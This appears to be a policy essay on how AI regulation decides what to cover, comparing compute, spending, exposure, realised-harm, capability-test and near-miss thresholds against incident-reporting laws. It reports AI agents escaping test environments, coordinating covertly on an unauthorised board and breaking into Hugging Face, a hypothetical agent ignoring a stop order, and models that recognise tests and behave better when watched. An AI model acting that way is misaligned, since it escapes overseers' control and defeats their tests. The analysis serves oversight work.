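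Proposals for an industry regulator take a similar approach. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers. Someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

Bommasani and colleagues doubt that ordinary measures of company size can identify the right companies to regulate. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, while a threshold on total size could include a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. For example, a law whose only condition was $500 million in revenue would cover a supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue and a $30 million AI budget. The state laws avoid this by also requiring a model above the compute threshold.

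Ball and Ramakrishnan's version avoids the supermarket problem because it counts only spending on advanced AI. But like Anthropic's framework, it would exempt a startup that spent $200 million a year and trained a model as large as Heron.

They accept that their approach could miss dangerous models if many smaller developers become able to build them, and say they "do not have any very good answer" to that problem. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure and argue that the largest developers would still need special rules. They are less worried that companies will split up to stay below the threshold, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

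Spending is a better early signal than revenue because a company chooses its research budget before it has a product or paying customers. The $1 billion threshold would apply as soon as a company planned to spend that much in the current year. Like training compute, spending is an input, and it is a poor measure of exposure because a developer could spend $2 billion on research and have no users.

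### A model with no users

Suppose Heron's developer had never released it and had run 5,000 copies inside the company to write software and do AI research. Heron would have no registered business users, monthly users or revenue of its own, so an exposure threshold would never apply, no matter what Heron could do.

A revenue threshold might still cover the developer because of its other products. If the company earned $900 million a year from an older chatbot, it would be above the state threshold, and a law could require it to manage the risks of its internal models too. But if the company sold nothing and was funded entirely by investors, a revenue threshold would not cover it. A threshold on research spending would cover the company in either case if it spent enough.

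Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade for profit on financial markets. The model has no customers, but its trades could affect millions of people who have never heard of it. The danger would also depend on the company's trading strategies and on the staff and other systems working with the model, so testing the model alone would not be enough. Their proposed reports would cover models that a company was training or storing as well as those it had released.

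Exposure includes the systems a model can affect, so a regulator could try to measure it inside a company by counting the systems the model can reach. For Heron, that might mean listing the outside websites, suppliers' networks and cloud accounts that its 5,000 copies had permission to use. This list would be more informative than a count of zero customers, but it would give only a minimum, because a model that escapes its test environment can reach systems that are not on the list. The Cato Institute, a think tank, notes recent incidents in which models used internally escaped their developers' test environments.

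## Realised harm as a trigger: what is counted and when it is known

Heron's agent failed the same way in November and February, but only the February failure would cross a harm threshold, because only that one hurt a patient.

A harm threshold avoids many of the errors of using a proxy. It can cover any model that hurts somebody, including a small biology model, a distilled student model or a model with no customers. It also rewards developers whose safeguards work. But it is a good trigger only if harm is what regulators care about, and if they can count it, trace it to a model and learn of it in time to act.

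A regulator deciding what to do about Heron is concerned with future harm, and past harm depends partly on luck. Suppose two companies run the same faulty agent, and each has a 10% chance per month of injuring someone. After six months, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one company has injured someone. A regulator who acted only on injuries would then treat two equal risks differently.

A death, a stolen password and a humiliating picture have no common unit, so legislators also have to decide which harms to count, and they have made very different choices.

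### Definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), including theft or tampering, counts if it results in death or bodily injury, and so does loss of control of a model. One injured person is enough in either case. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it exceeds the law's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception of the developer, requires no injury.

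The catastrophe must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If Heron's bad advice led 60 doctors in 60 clinics to prescribe a dangerous dose, its developer probably wouldn't have to report anything, because Heron would have done none of these things. A fall in a company's share price also doesn't count as property damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

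The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definition. The EU defines "serious incident" more broadly. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, summarises the Code's deadlines. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets similar deadlines for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those in some medical devices.

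The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines AI incidents and hazards to make data about them comparable. An "incident" is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure or violates rights. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Heron's near miss in November was a hazard, and the injury in February was an incident.

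| Definition | Least severe event that counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, critical safety incident | One bodily injury, if it follows loss of control or unauthorised access to weights; otherwise a catastrophe, or deception that shows a higher risk of one | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, critical safety incident | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent |
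| EU, serious incident (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment; infringement of fundamental rights; a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| EU, serious incident (high-risk systems) | Similar harms, without a separate cybersecurity category | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
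| OECD, incident | Any harm of the kinds it lists | None |
| OECD, hazard | No harm, if harm was plausible | None |

If a thief copied Heron's weights and nobody got hurt, a developer following the EU's code would have five days to report the theft. Neither California nor New York would require a report until the theft led to an injury, when it might be too late to recover the weights. An agent could also do $900 million of damage in a cyberattack without triggering a report in either state, unless it injured someone or deceived its developer. The same attack would be a serious incident under the EU's code.

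When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer learns of a patient's injury on 1 March. On 8 March it has good reason to believe that its model got out of control and caused the injury, and on 10 April it confirms this. New York's deadline is 11 March, because its 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California's law requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, California's 15 days start on 10 April and end on 25 April, more than six weeks after New York's deadline.

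For a high-risk system, Article 73 requires the company to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, so a slow investigation can't delay it indefinitely. Both EU systems allow an incomplete initial report. Under the code, the developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

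### Why a rising count is hard to read

Official reports may eventually provide a reliable count of serious incidents, but the public can't see them yet. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, according to Counsel Stack. New York's first summary is due a year later. An incident that happens just after one summary may not appear in any public count for nearly a year.

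EU incident reports may also go to different authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes draft guidance for high-risk systems in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure. Companies in those sectors would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and all other incidents under the sector's own rules. This would spare them duplicate paperwork, but a count of Article 73 reports alone would miss most incidents in those sectors.

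For now, researchers mostly rely on public collections of incident reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to find news reports about AI incidents and collect information on their effects. Bommasani and colleagues note that it relies mostly on the press. Both can include harms that no law requires anyone to report, but they will miss most harms that never become public.

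Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up from 149 in 2023. That is an increase of 56%, but it doesn't show that AI became 56% more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents is a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Assuming the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, but rose by 30% if use grew by only 20%. A change in press attention could also explain the whole increase in recorded harms. If journalists had reported 5% of harms in 2023 and 8% in 2024, the count would have risen by 60% with no change in the actual number of harms.

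Press attention also varies by type of harm. A fake video of a politician is easy to notice and makes a good story. A thousand people wrongly refused a loan may never learn that software assessed them, so they would not know to tell a journalist.

A useful rate needs a denominator that counts the cases in which the harm could occur. For loan scoring, it could be the number of applicants assessed, and for AI agents, the number of actions they take without a person's approval. Dividing all incidents by the total number of AI users would mix fake videos with hospital accidents, and the rate could fall just because more people had started using AI to write emails. A good denominator corrects for growing use, but the rate could still rise because the press reported more cases, so regulators would also need a consistent way of finding them, such as checking a random sample of loan decisions each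 year.

### Tracing harm to a model

People may agree that an injury happened but disagree about whether the model caused it. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one to which the model "materially" contributes. They exclude risks from information that was already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. This exclusion presumably exists because the model may have changed little if a criminal could have found the same instructions in a library. But it requires investigators to judge what the criminal could have found without the model.

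Cause is easiest to establish when the developer has a record of each step. If Heron's logs show that it continued after receiving an order to stop and then disconnected the pharmacy, investigators can trace the wrong dose to the model. According to act legal, the European Commission worries that a company may overwrite or scatter the relevant information before it learns of an incident. The code therefore expects developers to document warning signs in advance and keep the records for at least five years. Article 73 also requires a company to tell the authorities before it alters a high-risk system in a way that could affect the investigation. These measures help little when someone has downloaded a model and run it on a private computer.

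Some harms show up only in statistics. Suppose that 60 users of a medical chatbot suffer a rare kind of poisoning in a year, and doctors would have expected 40 cases among similar people without the chatbot. The chatbot then probably caused about 20 of them:

share of cases due to the chatbot = (60 − 40) ÷ 60 = 33%

If a chatbot probably caused 20 of 60 poisonings, the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in three without other evidence. An investigator who asked of each case whether the chatbot more likely than not caused it could answer no all 60 times, so a threshold that required proof for each injury would count none of them.

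A regulator can find this kind of harm by comparing groups if the groups are similar. Ensuring this is as hard here as it is for ChatGPT users in distress.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began making large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 270,000 a day. It estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't show how many of the people in the images had consented.

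The responses came quickly by the standards of regulation:

| Date in January 2026 | Response | Days since 29 December |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacts X | 7 |
| 9 | X restricts Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers | 11 |
| 10 | Indonesia temporarily blocks Grok | 12 |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces limits on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing | 16 |
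| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | 28 |

If Grok had produced the images at a steady rate, it would have made about 1.9 million before Ofcom first contacted X. Opening an investigation doesn't itself stop people from making images. Indonesia's block and X's own restrictions were the early steps that could directly reduce the number of images made, and they came on days 11 to 16.

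Incident-reporting laws contributed little to this speed. In California, the images would have counted as a critical safety incident only if they came with one of the harms on the state's list. Under the EU's code, a developer could have had 15 days to report an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to mental health. Counted from 29 December, the deadline would have been 13 January, the day after Ofcom opened its investigation. The authorities learned of the harm sooner because users posted the images publicly. If the same number of people had made them on their own computers with a downloaded model, the authorities might have had no sign of the harm.

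The regulators could also use existing laws. Ofcom opened its investigation under Britain's Online Safety Act and the Commission under the Digital Services Act, and neither had to show that Grok exceeded a compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which strongly defends such thresholds, concedes that they are poorly suited to non-consensual sexual imagery. Making these images doesn't require a frontier model, and Grok's place inside a social network probably made the problem much worse.

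The harm threshold worked reasonably well here, in that visible harm led to action within weeks. It was still too late for the people in the first images, because deleting a picture from X doesn't remove the copies that strangers have saved.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

A company that hires fewer junior programmers because it uses AI doesn't injure anyone in a particular incident. The people it would have hired may never know why they didn't get an interview. If AI is reducing their chances, the effect will appear first as a small difference in employment statistics.

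Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford University, looked for AI's effects on employment in the payroll records of ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. In the August 2025 version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they reported a 13% relative decline since late 2022 in the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up better.

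Sceptics point out that interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and that technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could explain why those companies stopped hiring young programmers. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm over the same period. If a firm loses a big contract and cuts all its staff equally, the comparison removes the effect. But it wouldn't remove the effect of interest rates if firms short of money cut junior programmers more than other staff.

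The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that it had found no discernible disruption in the American labour market since ChatGPT's release. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford result. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 1% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would change total employment by about 0.13%, which is easy to miss in national data. Both findings could be correct without establishing the cause. To make progress, researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, which requires usage data that few developers publish.

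A threshold on lost jobs would also need a rule for deciding what counts as harm and weighing it against any benefits. A young programmer who can't find work is clearly worse off, but customers may benefit from cheaper software, and the programmer may find a different job. None of the incident definitions in the table has such a rule, and a gradual fall in hiring would not normally meet any of them. A developer would probably have to report job losses only if they involved a separate violation, such as illegal discrimination.

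### How much harm a late signal can prevent

The delay matters less when a harm would otherwise continue for a long time. If it happens at a steady rate and the response stops it completely, then

share of harm prevented = 1 − (response time ÷ time the harm would otherwise last)

Suppose people would have kept making the Grok images at the same rate for a year, but the restrictions on day 16 stopped them. The restrictions would have prevented about 96% of that year's images. Now suppose AI reduces young people's employment for five years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Stanford study appeared 33 months after the release. If governments accepted it immediately and took another 12 months to respond, they could prevent at most 25% of the harm. Any time spent arguing about the cause would lower that share.

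A single disaster can be over before anyone has to report it. An agent could destroy a bank's records in an afternoon, well before even New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. The report could then only help to limit the resulting damage or prevent another attack.

How often a harm happens also affects how soon it crosses a threshold. A chatbot that injures 80 users a year would reach a threshold of three injuries in about two weeks, if somebody recorded every case. Catastrophes that happened once every 20 years would take about 60 years to reach a threshold of three, and a long period without one would be weak evidence that the risk was low. A regulator could set the threshold at a single catastrophe, but it would still act only after that catastrophe had happened.

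Realised harm is therefore a good trigger for injuries that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as chatbot fraud that victims notice quickly and banks can refund. It works poorly for injuries that are rare, slow to appear or irreversible. Sexualised images fall in between because they are frequent and visible but only partly reversible. For catastrophic misuse, Transformer makes much the same objection to measuring a model's demonstrated impact, because this can be done only after release, which may be too late.

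In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early, before there is evidence of harm, may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect better evidence in the meantime, and they want California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The dilemma is milder for frequent harms, since a regulator can learn a lot from the early cases while most of the harm is still preventable.

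### Adverse event reporting

Harm data can be useful even when they arrive too late to serve as a trigger. Bommasani and colleagues recommend an adverse event reporting system, through which developers, users and others would tell a government agency about harm or unexpected failures. Governments already run such systems for vaccines, aircraft and cyberattacks.

The strongest argument for using realised harm as a trigger is that a regulator doesn't need to list every danger in advance. A capability test can detect only what its designers thought to test for. An agency that asks for reports of damage to life, property or financial interests can learn of a danger nobody imagined, because people can describe what happened without knowing the cause. If three hospitals report that their pharmacy systems went down at night, an analyst might notice that all three use the same agent before any of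 the hospitals does.

Reports can then help people who haven't yet suffered the harm. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of the EU's rules. The system begins with an injury, but the fourth hospital would still be warned if the agency told it about the other three. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to share reports with regulators who know the field, so that a medical regulator, for example, could use its existing powers without waiting for a new AI law.

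Bommasani and colleagues also expect the costs of reporting to be fairly low, because a company has to report only when something goes wrong. Costs can still be large for the agency that handles the reports. They cite an estimate that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory reports of cyber incidents, although they believe the benefits far exceed this. A report is only a starting point for finding the cause, and they treat reporting as a complement to controlled trials and large studies, which would be needed to settle a case like the medical chatbot's.

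Deciding how much reporting to require is hard. Bommasani and colleagues recommend beginning with a tightly defined set of harms, since some systems in other fields collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. A narrow list conflicts somewhat with the aim of finding unexpected harms. An agency can reduce the conflict by defining the damage narrowly and leaving the cause open, for example by requiring reports of every serious injury involving an AI agent, whatever the agent did. It can also require developers to report a short list of harms while letting users report anything. User reports are also useful because some developers will fail to report even mandatory events. In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence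 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

One of their suggestions would weaken the system. They would consider exempting developers from some mandatory reports if they test thoroughly before release and publish a summary of the results. That would encourage testing, but reports are supposed to reveal the harms nobody thought to test for. A developer with excellent tests might reasonably get a simpler form or a longer deadline, but it should still have to report injuries.

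California and New York have adopted part of this approach. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. But the same definition of an incident applies to both groups, so a hospital pharmacist could not use the portal to report a near miss like the one in November. California's legislature would have to amend the definition in SB 53 to allow such reports. New York can expand reporting more easily because its new AI office may add requirements by regulation, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

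## Capability tests and near misses: the 2026 agent intrusions as a case

Capability tests measure what a model can do, usually before its release. Near misses show what it did on an occasion when it caused little damage. The testers who watched Heron write working attacks in June would have learned something about the agent that its training budget could not have shown. So would a hospital pharmacist who saw its near miss in November, three months before the injury. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates of that case make it possible to compare both signals with the other kinds of threshold.

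### From test scores to levels

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a guide from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, defines a capability threshold as a specific ability that may make a model pose unacceptable risks unless somebody takes precautions. Its example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. According to the guide, developers' safety frameworks use this kind of threshold more than any other.

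To apply a capability threshold, a developer's staff work out which abilities an attacker would need from the model. They choose tasks that test those abilities, run the model on them and compare its results with those of experts or earlier models. Then they judge whether the results show that the model has the ability the threshold describes. If so, the model moves up to a level with its own list of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum considers how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold to be an open question, so two companies with identical scores could assign different levels.

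OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and safeguards, presents this classification as a precaution.

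Developers have taken the same approach to biology. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a danger will lead to more false alarms but fewer misses.

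Ruling out an ability is hard because a test score depends on details that the ability's description leaves open. Suppose a framework puts Heron at the upper level if it can attack a small company's network from start to finish, and the testers build a practice network on which this takes 20 steps. If the steps are independent and Heron gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 98% in 67%. A modest improvement in reliability per step can therefore turn a model that rarely completes the attack into one that usually does.

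The number of attempts matters too. An attacker who can try 20 times with the weakest of these versions has a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If testers make only ten attempts and Heron fails them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on network attacks in April and May 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that models were improving at cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. These results are valuable partly because AISI doesn't sell the models it tests.

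Capability tests avoid several of the problems with compute thresholds. The same test applies to a distilled model, a heavily post-trained model and a small biology model, however much compute their training used. But a test of the model alone can miss what happens when people connect it to other systems. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about how people use a model after its release.

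The guide also describes the "outcome-based" threshold, a variant that Meta introduced in 2025. Assessors start from an intolerable outcome and a scenario that could produce it, then ask whether the model could uniquely enable that scenario. They do this before any harm occurs, so the threshold does not measure realised harm, despite its name. The word "uniquely" makes it quite permissive. If skilled criminals can already break into hospitals, a model that lets unskilled ones do it a hundred times more often might not cross the threshold.

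### Models that recognise a test

The International AI Safety Report found that some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model might do worse than it can on a capability test, leading testers to assign it too low a level. On a behaviour test, which measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, it might behave well only because it is being observed.

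Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. In 200 runs, testers will see about ten forbidden actions if the model recognises no tests, about two if it recognises 80% of them, and probably none if it recognises 98% (the chance of seeing none is 82%). The model is equally dangerous in ordinary use in all three cases, but its test results improve as it recognises more tests. Kaplan raised this difficulty about Anthropic's misbehaviour scores.

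The problem may be growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator page, lists a story from The Decoder in which OpenAI reportedly says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A headline is thin evidence, and this one gives no rate. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its real use.

Tests also have limits unrelated to recognition. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the same expert review on an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests can't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. A practice network lacks the night-shift staff, forgotten passwords and open supplier systems that a real one may have.

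### What a near miss adds

A near miss happens in the real world, so it can reveal a weakness that no test designer imagined. Heron's testers might never have thought to check whether a network maintenance agent would stop when ordered to. A near miss also provides evidence about how a system tends to behave. A test might show that Heron can disconnect hospital machines, but only the November event shows that it will do so against an order.

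Near misses, however, come later than tests, and somebody has to notice them. A capability test produces a score every time, but an agent that enters the wrong system and leaves may be recorded only in a log that nobody reads. How much damage an event causes also depends on the people who respond to it, since an alert engineer can turn a potential disaster into a near miss.

People can disagree about whether an event was a near miss. The July attack was realised harm for Hugging Face, which suffered a break-in, but a near miss for a regulator worried about attacks on power grids.

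### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the agents had instructions to hack, but none to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. About 1,200 agents found a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In its report on the case, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, which OpenAI had not authorised.

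Mission Local describes the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers to the test, while METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents were responding to being in a test, and the test gave them a reason to misbehave. People usually worry about test recognition for a different reason, which is that a model might behave too well under observation.

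Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, KQED reports. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | 156 before |
| April and May | AISI publishes results on network attacks | About 6 to 14 weeks before |
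| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried it out | 9 |
| 10 August | A California official says the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold | 30 |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood, an AI safety research group, publish independent reports; OpenAI publishes its own | 46 |

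Each kind of threshold would have provided different information about this attack:

| Kind of threshold | What it would have shown | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | At most, that the model behind the agents was large | Before training ended |
| Capability | That OpenAI's models could be a serious cyber danger | From 5 February, five months before |
| Exposure | Nothing about these agents, which were working in a test and not for customers | Never |
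| Near miss | That agents would leave a test environment and attack an outside company | 13 July at the earliest; 20 July for OpenAI |
| Harm, as California defines it | Nothing, because nobody died or suffered injury and no catastrophe occurred | Never |

The capability rating was the earliest warning of this danger, but it concerned a model that OpenAI had released in February, and the agents in July may well have used a newer one. The rating was also general. It was a reason to expect that OpenAI's models could help with cyberattacks, but not that a group of them would leave a test and attack a particular company in July.

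The near miss provided a specific warning, but too late for Hugging Face. Other companies that host AI models or data could still have used the warning, so the delay mattered for them. OpenAI presumably didn't know between 13 and 20 July that it had anything to warn them about. If it had rerun the same test on 17 July, the agents might have attacked someone else.

Hugging Face was one of several targets. Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announces a California review, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which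 models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

### Why California required no report

SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it did not require OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, to tell the state about the attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) contrasts this with Governor Newsom's description of the law as cutting-edge. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

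SB 53 sets two conditions for a report, one on training compute and one mostly on harm. If no report was required, the model may have been trained with too little compute, or the harm may have been too slight.

The public evidence mostly suggests that the attack fell outside California's law because of how the law defines harm, not because of the model's size. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law sets a high bar and covers only deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack involved none of these. Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for new definitions of critical safety incidents that would include loss-of-control events such as this attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). New definitions would not have helped if the model's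 size were the only problem.

Anthropic's McCandlish gave the other explanation in December, reliance on the compute threshold, which he attributed to a California review. He probably meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared in response to the executive order. The explanation could be true, but nobody has published a compute figure for the model behind the agents. Even if true, it is incomplete, because the attack would not have met the harm condition at any model size.

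The two explanations lead to different reforms. The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack under each.

| Change to SB 53 | If training took more than 10^26 operations | If training took between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No report | No report |
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | No report | No report |
| Count loss of control even without an injury | Report | No report |
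| Make both changes | Report | Report |

Lowering the compute threshold alone would have made no difference. Changing the incident definition alone would have been enough only if the model was large, so a legislature that doesn't know the model's size would need to make both changes to be sure of a report next time.

However, a developer can be required to report that a model deceived it, even if nobody is hurt. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes further details about the agents' cooperation that emerged in the following weeks. Snow spoke 16 days before the independent reports, so he may not have had all the evidence. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI by coordinating covertly on an unauthorised message board, but would still have to show that they had not just used a channel that OpenAI wasn't watching.

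### California's review

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the state's review to 16 November. The Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The governor published the recommendations two days later, with a warning that the risk of catastrophe will grow if oversight does not keep up with the technology.

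The review's main remedy for the reporting gap is to remove the injury requirement. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody. This would cover Heron's near miss in November and, if the model was large enough, the attack on Hugging Face. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.

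In August, OpenAI had asked California for a narrower rule, Engadget reports. It would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That closely describes the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not cover Heron's near miss, because Heron was already in use at the hospital and did not break into anything. A definition based on the most recent incident tends to have this weakness, since the next one may look different. The state's wording is broader, but drafters will have to decide how much disobedience counts as loss of control. If an agent that deletes one file against instructions counts, the state could receive thousands of reports a week.

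A shorter deadline would also have helped less than it may seem. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible on 20 July. Its report would have been due on 4 August under the present 15-day rule and on 22 July, nine days after the attack ended, under the proposed one. The state would have gained 13 days, but no reporting deadline could have shortened the week in which OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. Better monitoring during tests could shorten that delay, which makes it the more useful part of OpenAI's proposal.

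The review also recommends letting state officials order a model shut down if they have strong evidence that it is about to cause a catastrophe or might well slip out of human control, according to UA.News. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A shutdown is a much more severe consequence than a report, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for it. This power would not have stopped the July attack, which had ended a week before OpenAI knew whose agents were involved, but it might have stopped a second one.

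Sources differ on which companies the proposed safety standards would cover. The Governor of California refers to "all AI companies", while Wiblin and UA.News describe rules for large developers of advanced models. If Wiblin and UA.News are right, legislators still have to define "large", and the compute threshold is the existing way to do so. The Department of Technology will review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer separately, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

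None of the November recommendations is law. Legislators return on 7 December, and Wiblin explains that a law they pass next year would by default take effect in January 2028, about 17 and a half months after the attack. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 20-fold in that time. An urgency measure would take effect on the day the governor signed it, but needs two-thirds of both houses. If the governor signed one at the end of January 2027, six and a half months after the attack, task length would have grown about threefold at the same rate. A special session needs only a simple majority, and its laws take effect about three months after it ends.

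Existing law allowed a faster response, though it did not prevent the attacks either. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks in the same week as the governor's announcement. He didn't have to show that the model exceeded a compute threshold or that the attack was a critical safety incident. A lawsuit can compensate a victim and make developers more careful, but someone has to know whom to sue.

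### The Australian Medicare portal

A government can learn of an intrusion long after it happens. On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access began | 11 July | 18 June |
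| The affected organisation or its government knew | By 13 July | 10 September |
| Delay | At most 2 days | 84 days |

The delay consists of the time somebody took to discover the access and the time they then took to tell the government. The two dates don't show how long each part lasted, and the remedy depends on that. If nearly all of the 84 days passed before anyone discovered the access, a reporting deadline would have changed little and developers need better monitoring. If the discovery came in June, a two-day deadline would have brought the report forward by most of the summer.

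A government can't start checking patients' records or close the route into a health insurance portal until it knows about an intrusion, so even a short delay can matter. If model capabilities double every four months, they grow by about 60% in 84 days, so agents with the same access in September would probably have been considerably more capable than those in June.

Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff caught the intrusion within days. If the same agents had entered a small clinic's network, there might have been no disclosure on 16 July and nothing for OpenAI to connect to its tests on 20 July. Near misses that become public are therefore more likely to involve well-defended targets, and a regulator who counts only public cases will underestimate how often agents get into weaker targets.

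In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also describes agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee says British regulation lacks, among other things, mandatory incident reporting, controls on the internal use and training of models, and a power to stop them. Neither an exposure threshold nor a safety check at release would cover internal use and training.

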